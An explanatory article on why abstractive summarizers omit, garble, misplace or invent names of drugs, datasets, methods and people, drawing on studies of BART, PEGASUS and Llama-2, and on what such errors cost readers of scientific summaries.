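# Omitted and invented names in machine-written summaries, and what they cost in scientific text

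## How names go wrong in a summary

An abstractive summarizer is a program that summarizes a source text in new words instead of copying sentences from it. Such programs often make mistakes with names. They may omit a drug or dataset that the source depends on, or replace its name with a vaguer phrase, and they sometimes add a name that the source never contained.

In *Named Entity Inclusion in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Berezin and Batura (2023) invented two versions of a sentence to illustrate why names matter: "Famous North-American scientist suggested a new way of training AI algorithms" and "Andrew Ng from Stanford suggested a new way of training feed-forward neural networks." Both may be true of the same paper, but only the second gives a reader anything to check. A reader who doubts it can search Ng's publications for a method of training feed-forward networks (networks in which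 signals run from input to output without looping back). The first version fits many scientists, and "AI algorithms" covers most of the field. It is also hard to catch as an error because nothing in it is false.

### How a summarizer writes

An extractive summarizer, the older kind, picks whole sentences from the source and joins them. It can lose a name by skipping the sentence that contains it. It can also copy "our method beat the baseline" without the earlier sentence that named the method. But unlike an abstractive summarizer, it cannot misspell or invent a name, because it copies every word from the source.

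It writes one token at a time. A token is a word, or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the source and whatever it has written so far. The program takes a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For a source x and a summary of T tokens, the probability of the whole summary is a product:

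P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

This product makes no distinction between names and other words, but names tend to be longer in tokens. The language model BERT splits naloxone, the antidote to opioid overdose, into four pieces (na, lo, xon, e) and acetyltransferase into seven, according to *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020). BERT analyses text and does not write summaries, but summarizers use similar vocabularies. A model with such a vocabulary has to get four choices right in a row to write "naloxone". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, still lists technical jargon, proper nouns and institution names among the words on which this splitting lowers performance.

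From about 2019 to 2023, the usual abstractive summarizer was a model first trained on general text and then fine-tuned (trained further) on documents paired with human-written summaries, called reference summaries. BART and PEGASUS are two well-known models of this type. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, trained their model to restore documents they had damaged by hiding 30% of the tokens and shuffling the sentences. BART takes in the whole source at once and writes its output from left to right. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, chose an exercise closer to summarizing. They removed whole sentences from a document, preferring those that shared the most words with the rest, and trained the model to write the missing sentences from what remained. They then fine-tuned it on 12 collections, including scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv and the medical database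 PubMed, with each paper's abstract as the reference summary.

Summarizing has since moved to large language models, a shift that *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, 2024) treats as a new era in the field. A general-purpose model needs only the source and a plain-language instruction, with no fine-tuning on reference summaries, but it still writes token by token. Most of the figures on lost and invented names come from the older fine-tuned models and may not hold for current ones, though the problem remains. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that when large language models summarize patient records, evaluators find missing clinical information more often than any other kind of failure. That finding covers all missing information, including names.

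### What counts as a name

A named entity, or name for short, is an expression that picks out one specific thing. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder), which describes a competition for programs that find names in news text, gives the classic, narrow definition: phrases that contain the names of persons, organizations and locations. Its example sentence, about the U.N. official Ekeus heading for Baghdad, has one name of each type. A fourth category covered the remaining entities, such as the adjective "Italian" and a motor rally. Software that marks such expressions and assigns each a type performs named entity recognition, or NER.

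These categories miss most of what a scientific paper is about. Luan, He and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Identification of Entities, Relations, and Coreference for Scientific Knowledge Graph Construction*, annotated 500 abstracts from artificial intelligence conferences with categories of their own:

- tasks, such as image segmentation
- methods, such as the software CoreNLP or "kernel method"
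- metrics, such as F1 or BLEU
- materials, such as the dictionary database WordNet
- other scientific terms
- generic expressions, such as "model", "approach" or "it"

Many of these are ordinary lower-case phrases that no one would call proper names. They still function as names, because a specialist can tell from "kernel method" what the authors used, but not from "approach". Luan and colleagues describe the generic expressions as uninformative by themselves, and annotated them only where they linked to something else in the text. A summarizer that replaces a method's name with "a new approach" turns an informative entity into a generic one, and often the summary contains nothing for it to link to.

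Biomedicine has its own classes of names, including chemicals, diseases, genes and gene variants. *Enhancing Scientific Named Entity Recognition via Large Language Models* (2026) uses as a test a standard collection of 1,500 PubMed documents annotated for chemicals and diseases. *BioBERT* (2019) gives BRCA1 and c.248T>C as examples of proper nouns that mostly only biomedical researchers understand. The string c.248T>C stands for a change of one DNA letter, from T to C, at position 248 of a gene's coding sequence, so changing one digit makes it denote a different mutation.

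How a study defines a name affects what it can find. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared one-sentence summaries of scientific papers by people and by language models, and found that most of the models' summaries contained fewer named entities for their length than people's did (the exception was gpt-oss). The count came from a small general-purpose NER model that has no category for methods or datasets, so it probably missed many of the names that matter most in such a sentence. Nearly all the models also wrote summaries longer than intended, which lowers the density of names even if none is missing.

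### Five errors in one abstract

The errors are easiest to tell apart on a single text. Here is an invented abstract of four sentences:

> We trained an artificial neural network to predict major bleeding in patients who take blood thinners. The training data came from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. On new patients the network reached an AUROC of 0.84 for warfarin and 0.71 for apixaban. Logistic regression reached 0.69 for both drugs.

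Warfarin and apixaban are blood thinners. AUROC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who bled than to one who did not, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Error | Sentence in the summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain omission | The network predicts major bleeding with an AUROC of 0.84 for warfarin. | Apixaban is gone, and the weaker result with it. |
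| Vague substitution | A machine-learning model predicts bleeding from hospital records. | General phrases replace "artificial neural network" and "MIMIC-IV". |
| Garbled name | An artificial network predicts major bleeding. | One word of a three-word name is missing. |
| Unsupported name | The training data came from eICU. | eICU is a real database of hospital records, but the abstract does not mention it. |
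| Misplaced name | The AUROC was 0.84 for apixaban and 0.71 for warfarin. | Both drugs are in the abstract, but each has the other's result. |

Plain omission and vague substitution both count as name omission because the reader no longer learns which thing the source named. Both leave the remaining statements true, whereas an unsupported or misplaced name usually makes a statement false.

In *Named Entity Recognition Based Automatic Generation of Research Highlights*, Rehman, Sanyal and colleagues (2022) give a hypothetical example of a garbled name. Research highlights are the short list of main findings that some journals print beside the abstract. If a summarizer writes "artificial network" for "artificial neural network", the error could corrupt the meaning of the whole name and the sentence around it. A garbled name also overlaps with the other categories, because a program that compares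 strings will count one missing name and one unsupported name where a human reader sees a single error.

The eICU sentence also both omits a name and introduces a wrong one, because it replaces the right database with another. Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, found a real case when they tested language models on summarizing English news in 24 other languages. One article mentioned a semi-final of the Scottish Cup. The German summary got this right, the Hungarian one changed the semi-final to the final, and the Turkish one placed the match in a "Champions Cup".

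Ryu and colleagues define their two failure modes as sets. Write E_src, E_ref and E_gen for the entities in the source, the reference summary and the generated summary. Then

E_hall = E_gen \ (E_src ∪ E_ref)  and  E_omit = E_ref \ E_gen,

where the backslash means "without". The hallucinated entities are those in the generated summary that occur in neither the source nor the reference summary. The omitted ones are those in the reference summary that the generated summary lacks. By these definitions the Champions Cup is hallucinated, but the Scottish Cup is omitted only if the human writer of the reference summary had mentioned it. And a misplaced name falls into neither set. The sentence with the two drugs swapped contains exactly the right names, so any check that only compares lists of names will pass it.

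BART's published examples contain two of these errors. One source was a news article about coral reefs off Fiji, in which fish protect the coral from a bacterium called *Vibrio corallilyticus*. BART's one-sentence summary omits the bacterium and attributes the work to "a study in the journal Science", which Lewis and colleagues themselves flag as unsupported. Another article concerned Anne Sacoolas, who had immunity as a diplomat's wife. The summary gets her name right but calls her a "US diplomat".

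### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Researchers call content that the source does not support a hallucination, and they usually sort hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source, while an extrinsic one adds material that a reader could not infer from it. Paraphrases and sound inferences are not hallucinations. For summaries, the distinction goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020).

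Their main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had picked to run for mayor of London. One summarizer wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan is in the article, but as Goldsmith's likely rival, so the error is intrinsic. Another produced "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentions no Nigel, so that first name is extrinsic.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators examine four systems' summaries of 500 BBC articles. All three annotators agreed on an intrinsic hallucination in 17% to 20% of each system's summaries and on an extrinsic one in 63% to 72%. These figures include hallucinated wording of any kind, not only names, and all four systems are long out of date. The journalists' own one-sentence summaries had fewer intrinsic hallucinations (7%) but slightly more extrinsic ones (73%), because journalists add things they know, and these additions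 count as extrinsic hallucinations even when they are true.

Later authors kept the two words and changed what they mean. In Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output is anything that the source can neither confirm nor refute. They class as intrinsic a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the year in the source is 2019, even though 2021 appears nowhere in their source text. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, went further. They call output intrinsic if it contradicts the input or lacks support in it, and they keep "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Applied to the invented abstract, the three schemes come out like this:

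| Error in the summary | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two drugs' results swapped | intrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| eICU in place of MIMIC-IV | extrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| "At Stanford" added, with no university in the abstract | extrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic |
| Apixaban left out | no category | no category | no category |

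Both definitions are in current use. *InFi-Check* (2026) still classifies swapped entities as intrinsic errors and added information as extrinsic ones, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows the newer scheme. Readers therefore need to know which definition a paper uses before they can interpret its rate of "extrinsic hallucination". The terms "misplaced name" and "unsupported name" are safer, and correspond to "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" as Maynez and colleagues use them.

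The bottom row of the table matters more than the disagreement over terms. All three schemes check whether text in the summary has support, and a missing name leaves no text to check. A summarizer could therefore cut its hallucination rate to zero by writing only sentences like the one about the famous North-American scientist.

### When leaving a name out is right

A summary has to leave out most of its source, including most of the names. In the collection of papers that Berezin and Batura used, the average paper has 4,938 words and its abstract has 220. They trained a summarizer to keep more names, and noticed that past a certain number the names began to displace other words from the source. So a missing name is an error only if it belonged in the summary. Salience is how much a piece of the source deserves a place in the summary.

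For papers that report experiments, *SciREX* (2020), a dataset of annotated scientific articles, offers a workable rule for which names to keep. Its entities are tasks, methods, metrics and datasets, and an entity is salient if it takes part in the article's evaluation. A summary should therefore name a dataset used to test the article's method, but it can omit one mentioned only in the review of earlier work.

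The rule is too generous for a very short summary, since nearly every name in the invented abstract would pass. In that case, it helps to check whether the remaining words depend on the name. A sentence that gives the network's AUROC for each drug can omit logistic regression, because both figures make sense without it, but it has to keep "warfarin", because 0.84 is the result for that drug alone. The choice also depends on the reader. "Hospital records" is a better phrase than "MIMIC-IV" in a newsletter for patients, but a researcher who wants to repeat the experiment needs the dataset's name.

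## Why summarizers drop names or supply wrong ones

Some causes make a summarizer invent names, others make it drop them, and a few do both. Experiments on summarizers support two causes, faulty training examples and memorized associations. Simple arithmetic shows that truncating a long source loses names. Explanations based on phrase probabilities or tuning for readability rest mostly on inference from other tasks.

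### Training examples with unsupported names

A fine-tuned summarizer learns by imitating reference summaries. Training adjusts the model to make each human-written token more probable, given the source x and the tokens before it. In symbols, it minimizes the loss

L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)],

where the y's are the tokens of the reference summary. Suppose the reference summary mentions Cardiff and the source does not. The model can lower its loss on that token only by getting better at guessing Cardiff from the context, so training rewards the guess.

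This situation is common in XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles used to train and test many summarizers. Each reference summary is the article's introductory sentence, and the source is the rest of the article. A reporter who has given a name in the first sentence may never repeat it. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, found that only about 79% of the names in XSum's reference summaries occur in the source, compared with 91% for Newsroom and 97% for CNN/Daily Mail, two other news collections. Their count was generous, since "Obama" in the article was enough to support "Barack Obama" in the summary, and it left out dates and numbers, which are missing from the source more often. According to Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, 55% of XSum's examples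 have a quantity in the summary, such as a date or a sum of money, but fewer than 16% of the test summaries have one that also appears in the article.

Scientific collections have the same problem, but its size is uncertain. Xiao and Carenini (2022), in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, found support in the paper for 71% of the names in PubMed abstracts and only 39% of those in arXiv abstracts. These figures are not comparable with Nan and colleagues', because Xiao and Carenini found support for 40% of the names in XSum, where Nan and colleagues found 79%. Xiao and Carenini also found more names per XSum summary (2.7 against 2.1), so they probably counted more kinds of expression, and they may have matched them more strictly. Abstracts are unlikely to name so many things that their papers never mention, so some of the mismatches probably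 come from differences in spelling and abbreviation, or from a general-purpose NER tool mislabelling technical terms.

Nan and colleagues suspected that the training data caused most of the invented names. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, tested the idea by varying the data. They sorted XSum's training examples into about 50,000 clean ones, in which the source contains every name in the reference summary, and about 150,000 noisy ones. Then they fine-tuned BART on several mixtures:

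- 50,000 clean examples
- 25,000 clean and 25,000 noisy examples
- 50,000 noisy examples
- 100,000 noisy examples

The noisier the training set, the smaller the share of names in BART's summaries that were factually correct. PEGASUS showed the same trend.

Meanwhile the summaries' ROUGE scores rose. ROUGE counts the word sequences that a summary shares with the reference summary, and XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported names in both the training and test sets. A model that has learned to predict what a BBC reporter would add therefore matches more of the reference. Cao and colleagues examined the unsupported names in summaries by BART, which had been trained on 50,000 noisy examples. Of the names that seemed to be true, 50.5% also appeared in the reference summary, compared with 12.7% of those that seemed to be false. Choosing a summarizer by its ROUGE score on such data may therefore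 favor the one that adds the most unsupported names.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Cao and colleagues used their own classifier to judge which names were correct, and it makes mistakes. Clean examples also differ from noisy ones in other ways. When Xiao and Carenini kept only the fully supported XSum examples, the average article grew from 374 to 483 words and the average reference summary shrank from 2.7 names to 1.9. A model trained on clean examples may make fewer errors partly because it has learned to write fewer names. Cao and colleagues report the share of names that are correct, which would not show a drop in the number of names.

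*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) supports the same conclusion. Steen and Markert changed people's first names in 13,660 news articles, had seven models summarize each one, and listed the people named in the summaries but not in the articles. They were studying gender bias, so the totals below leave out names whose gender they could not determine.

| Model | Fine-tuned to summarize on | Unsupported names of people |
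|---|---|---|
| BART | CNN/Daily Mail | 267 |
| BART | XSum | 1,677 |
| PEGASUS | CNN/Daily Mail | 194 |
| PEGASUS | XSum | 815 |
| Llama-2 chat, 7 billion parameters | nothing | 322 |
| Llama-2 chat, 13 billion parameters | nothing | 580 |
| Llama-2 chat, 70 billion parameters | nothing | 285 |

BART produced six times as many of these names after training on XSum as after training on CNN/Daily Mail, even though an XSum summary is a single sentence. The names also reflect the training set. BART trained on XSum wrote the name of Farai Sevenzo, a BBC contributor, 352 times. That model and PEGASUS often began summaries with a stock phrase from a BBC column, "In our series of letters from African - American journalists". The models trained on CNN/Daily Mail added the names of CNN contributors such as David Frum and Bob Greene.

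The Llama-2 models' most frequent additions include no such contributor. A general-purpose language model that summarizes on instruction has not been fine-tuned to reproduce XSum's patterns. This cause therefore matters most for older systems and for anyone who still fine-tunes a summarizer on a similar dataset.

### Phrase probabilities

Xiao and Carenini give a real case of vague substitution. An article described a dispute over a statue of a Royal Marine on the seafront at Portsmouth. PEGASUS summarized it as a campaign to keep "a statue of a Falklands War marine in Hampshire". The summary omits the name of the corps and replaces the city with the county. Hampshire is also an unsupported name, since the article never mentions it.

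One possible explanation lies in how a program picks words by their probability. Suppose that a paper uses LoRA, a method for fine-tuning a language model cheaply, and that the summarizer has reached the point where the method's name belongs. The numbers are invented:

| Next phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| a new method | 0.40 |
| LoRA | 0.25 |
| low-rank adaptation | 0.20 |
| Low-Rank Adaptation | 0.15 |

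The model gives a total probability of 0.60 to naming the method but splits it among three spellings, so a program that takes the most probable phrase writes "a new method". A program that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities would name LoRA in 60% of its attempts. Whether the name is dropped therefore depends on how the program chooses as well as on the model. It also depends on the spellings, because if two of them begin with the same token, their probabilities add up at that step and the name is more likely to be chosen.

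Length can hurt a name too, because the probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Take naloxone, which BERT's vocabulary splits into four pieces, and compare it with a two-token alternative (again with invented numbers):

naloxone: 0.55 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.40

an antidote: 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.43

A program that looks one token ahead would choose "naloxone", because 0.55 is more than 0.45. But many summarizers use beam search, which keeps several partial summaries at once and returns the one with the highest total score, and here that is the vaguer phrase. If the model gave each later piece of the name a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.90, "naloxone" would score 0.53 and win. Rare names are the most likely to be dropped, because the model gives their later pieces lower probabilities. Some programs average the score over the number of tokens, which removes much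 of the disadvantage for names made of many tokens.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) documented the splitting of probability among different forms of an answer, though in multiple-choice questions rather than summaries. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.", a rare way of writing the right answer. Holtzman and colleagues, who studied both GPT-2 and GPT-3, corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability by how probable the answer would be without the question. The correction raised the largest model's accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions but lowered accuracy from 74% to 63% on another, so competition between forms cannot fully explain the errors even in multiple-choice questions.

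They also point out that the problem is smaller when a model writes freely. If most of the probability belongs to valid wordings, the model will probably produce one of them. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition cannot change the model's choice if the probability on the unlisted forms is smaller than the gap between the top two candidates. In the LoRA example, the gap between "a new method" and "LoRA" is 0.15 and the other two spellings hold 0.35, so competition can decide the outcome. If "a new method" had 0.70 and the three spellings had 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, it would win even if the spellings were combined. The effect persists in newer models. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) still lists it as a critical consideration for anyone who compares probabilities,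 and controls for it with consistent formatting.

A related hypothesis does come from summarization. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, proposed that a model falls back on words that were frequent in its training data when it is unsure how to continue. They measured uncertainty as entropy,

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

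where the sum runs over every token y that could come next. Entropy is low when one token dominates and high when many are about equally likely. In BART it averaged 3.12 at the first token of a hallucinated passage and 2.39 at tokens that the source supported. However, the passages came from 500 human-written reference summaries, which van der Poel and colleagues had the model score. It is hardly surprising that BART was unsure at the points where a journalist had added something from outside the article.

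They also tried penalizing frequent words whenever entropy was high. For BART, one automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. We would expect a larger change if a preference for frequent words were a major cause of invention. None of this work counted the names that summaries replaced with generic phrases. Probability remains a plausible explanation for those replacements, but no one has tested it directly.

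### Memorized names and associations

A name that is in the summary but not in the source has to come from the model's training. Cao and colleagues traced some of these names, looking only at those that were factually correct. They trained one model on XSum and another on CNN/Daily Mail to fill in hidden names, and many of the names were probable only under the XSum model. For the names with the largest difference in probability between the two models, they retrieved the ten most similar training articles from each collection. The name occurred 2.19 times on average in the XSum articles and 0.77 times in the CNN/Daily Mail articles. The summarizer had apparently learned many such names during fine-tuning, from stories on the same subject.

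Xiao and Carenini found an error in PEGASUS's summary of a CNN article about Americans stranded in Yemen by fighting. The summary began with Ivan Watson of CNN meeting a family who hoped to leave the country. Watson is a real CNN correspondent, but the article does not mention him. Xiao and Carenini think PEGASUS most likely linked him to Yemen because other articles in the training set did, though they did not test this.

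Steen and Markert's experiment shows more directly that memory can override the source. They made 20 versions of each of 683 news articles, replacing people's first names but keeping their surnames. The models sometimes put the original name back, and they also added first names where an article gave only a surname. A manual check confirmed that most of the Llama-2 models' unsupported names were additions of this second kind, and Mikhail Gorbachev and Erich Honecker, the East German leader, were among the most frequent. Filling in a name from memory can produce the wrong person even when the article is unaltered. BART trained on XSum wrote "George W. Bush" 315 times and "George H. W. Bush" 25 times, yet the other names it added, such as Gorbachev and James Baker, suggest that many of the articles date from the father's presidency.

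In the same experiment, Steen and Markert found that memorized associations with gender and race had little effect on whose names most of the models left out of news summaries. They compared the odds that a man and a woman with otherwise similar roles would appear in the summary. Their score is the ratio of the two odds minus one, so zero means no difference. All seven models scored between 0.00 and 0.04 for gender, which is no evidence of bias. With names that American readers associate with Black or white people, six models again scored close to zero, but BART trained on XSum scored 0.17 and included the Black-associated names more often. However, the names that the models added without support were mostly men's. Steen and Markert warn that choosing content from a news article is relatively easy, and that bias might appear in harder settings.

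The associations a summarizer has learned for a name can also override a fact in the text. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with a name from another country. One paragraph described Antoine Richard, a French sprinter. When they changed only his name, to Naoki Tsukahara, BART wrote that the athlete "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother", although the paragraph still said that he was from France.

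BART trained on XSum made such errors in 13% of summaries overall and in 27% when the new name was Asian. PEGASUS made them in 5% of summaries with Asian names and in fewer than 2% with names from other regions. PEGASUS copied stretches of about eight tokens from the source on average, compared with two for BART. A summarizer that copies more has fewer chances to replace a name with a wrong one.

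Ladhak and colleagues traced the errors to the models' general training. Before any fine-tuning, they had each model complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" with a country. BART gave the right country for 71% of Asian names and 14% of names from the Americas. The more accurately a model predicted a nationality from names, the more often the summarizer inserted it, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 across models and training sets. Names from outside Wikipedia showed the same pattern (32% for Vietnam and 2% for France), so the models had not simply memorized the people. Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters cut the overall error rate to 7%, but Asian names remained the worst affected.

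More recent results suggest that this error has become rarer. In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with their own fine-tuned BART, which inserted a false nationality in 5.6% of summaries. Flan-T5, a model trained to follow a wide range of instructions, did so in 0.8% without any special treatment. They suspect that the instruction training helped, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that instruction training made the difference. The test also did not include the type of model used in current chatbots.

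*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible mechanism. The study examined two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features. It found some features that respond almost only to names the model has learned facts about, and others that respond to names it hasn't. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and its counterpart on "Michael Joordan". The features made the same distinction for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

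Ferrando and colleagues changed the features' strength while the model answered questions, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's internal state. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly every question, even about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, when it would otherwise have declined to answer. The effects were weaker in the other two models. The effects arise partly because the "unknown" feature suppresses the step in which the model fetches stored facts about a name.

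In a summary, a familiar name may trigger the same retrieval and bring in facts that compete with the source. That would fit the restored names in Steen and Markert's experiment, but Ferrando and colleagues tested questions, with no source text to summarize. In their tests, the "unknown" features were more active on titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The name of a method introduced in a new paper would also be new to a model, but it is still an open question whether the model is more likely to drop or paraphrase such a name.

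### Long sources and length limits

Scientific papers give a summarizer far more names to choose from than news articles do. Xiao and Carenini counted an average of 158 names in an arXiv paper and 6 in its abstract, compared with 28 in an XSum news article and about 3 in its reference summary.

Their results show how this affects omission. In one experiment, they kept only examples whose source contains every name in the reference summary, so a perfect summarizer could find them all. They then measured PEGASUS's reference recall, the share of names in the reference summary that also appear in the generated one.

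| Collection | Words per source | Names per source | Names per reference summary | PEGASUS's reference recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 483 | 32 | 1.9 | 59% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 672 | 39 | 4.4 | 51% |
| PubMed | 3,165 | 70 | 3.4 | 43% |
| arXiv | 6,479 | 162 | 2.3 | 38% |

Recall falls as the sources get longer. Four collections are too few to show that length is the reason, since the scientific ones also differ in vocabulary and the NER tool may work less well on them. But Xiao and Carenini ran into the same difficulty when they added a component that scores how likely each name is to belong in the summary. The component improved the match with the reference summary's names on three of the filtered collections but not on arXiv, probably because so few of the 162 names there were worth keeping.

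Some names never reach the summarizer because its input is limited in length. Cao and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both cut the source off at 1,024 tokens when they fine-tuned on XSum, whose BBC articles mostly fit within that limit. An average arXiv paper has about 6,000 words, and a word takes at least one token, so the same limit would keep at most about a sixth of the paper. If a dataset's name first appears after the cut, the model can only omit it or guess it. Programs that check summaries can have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues trained one to verify quantities, using articles cut to 400 tokens, and such a program cannot confirm a figure that comes later.

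Current language models can usually take in a whole paper, and a paper that is too long can be summarized section by section. But a model may not use all of the text it is given. Steen and Markert note that news summarizers can do well by relying on an article's opening, where reporters put the main facts. This would work badly for a scientific paper, because the names of datasets and materials often appear in the methods section. *OmitEHR* finds that missing information is the most common failure in language models' summaries of patient records, so omissions have persisted even though models can now take in longer texts. It does not show whether the models overlooked the information or treated it as unimportant.

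### Instructions and human preferences

The wording of a request can change which names a summary includes. To check that their bias score could detect bias, Steen and Markert added one sentence to a Llama-2 model's instructions, asking it to focus on the women in the text. The score rose from 0.04 to 0.71, meaning the odds of a woman's name appearing in the summary were now 71% higher than a man's.

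An instruction to write plainly, or for readers without technical training, could also lead a summarizer to replace specialist names with vaguer terms. If the source says "apixaban", "a blood thinner" is a natural way to follow that instruction. The substitution is then partly the user's choice, though the user may not have expected to lose the one word that identifies the drug.

Tuning on human preferences might also lead models to drop names, even without an instruction to do so. Developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Someone who compares two summaries without reading the source closely can see that one is clumsy or full of jargon, but probably won't notice that the other has lost the name of a dataset. If this happens often enough, training rewards smoother, vaguer text. *Not too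 long do read* found that most language models use fewer names for their length than human writers. This is consistent with the idea, but there are other possible explanations, including the limits of the NER tool. A proper test would compare the number of names in summaries by the same model before and after this tuning.

### Caution and vagueness

Efforts to stop a summarizer from inventing names can cause it to omit them. Zhao and colleagues observed that a summarizer can avoid hallucinations by sticking to general phrases, but the summary then contains very little information.

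A simple calculation shows when vagueness pays. Suppose that a training method or a scoring rule gives g points for a correct name, takes away r points for an invented one and gives nothing for a generic phrase. If a name has probability p of being correct, the expected score for writing it is

p × g − (1 − p) × r.

This is positive only if p is greater than r / (g + r). When the reward and the penalty are equal, writing a name raises the expected score if the name is more likely right than wrong. When the penalty is four times the reward, the name needs a probability above 0.80. When the rule only penalizes invention, g is zero, so "a new method" scores at least as well as the method's name, however likely the name is to be right.

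Source precision, the share of names in a summary that appear in the source, does not penalize omissions, so used alone it can favor a summary that leaves out most of the names it needs. Suppose a good summary of a paper needs four names. A summarizer that writes three of them correctly and invents a fourth has a source precision of 75%. Another that writes one correct name and uses generic phrases for the rest scores 100%.

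Training can also lead a summarizer to drop correct names. In one of Nan and colleagues' examples, BART summarized a study of coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands and added a comparison with the UK, which the article did not mention. After they removed training examples with unsupported names, the new model wrote, "The desire to drink coffee may be encoded in our DNA, according to scientists." This summary left out the UK, but also Italy and the Netherlands, which were in the article. The reference summary named no country either, so comparing the two would not reveal the omission.

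Remedies for invented names differ in how many correct names they cause a summarizer to omit. Across XSum as a whole, the same change to the training data lowered reference recall by less than one percentage point. SpanCopy, Xiao and Carenini's method for copying whole names from the source, raised PEGASUS's source precision on CNN/Daily Mail from 90% to 92% but lowered its reference recall from 47% to 43%. On PubMed, source precision rose from 67% to 69% and reference recall from 22% to 23%, so a summarizer can invent fewer names without omitting more.

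## What lost and wrong names cost in scientific summaries

The most direct evidence of harm comes from summaries of medical trials, where raters with medical training have checked whether a summary still describes the patients, the treatment and what it was compared with. For specialists in other fields, the harm is mostly inferred from what they use names for. For general readers, researchers have measured how often summaries overstate a finding, but not how often a lost name was the cause. None of these studies followed readers to see whether a bad summary led to a bad decision.

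### Comparing, finding and repeating research

Specialists use names to compare results, find papers and repeat experiments. Suppose a summary of the invented bleeding study says only that the network "scored 0.84 on hospital records". Without the name of the metric, readers can't judge the score. If 5% of the patients bled, a program that predicted "no bleeding" for everyone would have an accuracy of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.50, so 0.84 would be a poor accuracy but a good AUROC. Without the name of the database, a researcher whose own network scores 0.86 can't tell whether that network is better or was just tested on easier patients. Someone who searches a collection of summaries for "MIMIC-IV" or "apixaban" won't find this one, and nobody could repeat the experiment from it.

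A specialist who opens the paper can find these names in a minute. The loss matters more when people rely on the summary alone, as when a researcher screens hundreds of papers for a review or a program searches summaries instead of full papers.

A wrong name can do more damage than a missing one, because the reader has no reason to look it up. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, published a real case. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simplify expert-written summaries of computer science papers. One paper introduced PCFG-LA, a model that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. According to the original summary, it reached an F1 of 86.6%. This metric combines precision P (the share of the phrases it marked that were right) with recall R (the share of the right phrases that it marked):

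F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4o-mini called the result "an accuracy of 86.6%". Accuracy is a different metric from the one in the original, so a specialist might compare the figure with results measured differently. In the simplified text, PCFG-LA also did about as well as "another model that required a lot of manual adjustment". The original named that model as an unlexicalized PCFG parser, which a specialist would need to know to judge the result.

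The number survived, and language models seem fairly good at keeping numbers. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested 23 versions of language models by having them rewrite 4,000 abstracts. For every version, at least half of the rewrites kept every numeral in the original. Summaries probably keep fewer, because a rewrite doesn't have to be shorter. But the PCFG-LA example shows that a correct number is not enough if the name beside it is wrong. Even a short abstract gives a model several chances to get a name wrong. In the same collection, 86% of the abstracts contained capitalized terms, with a median of five different ones in each. That count would include MIMIC-IV but miss warfarin and other lowercase names.

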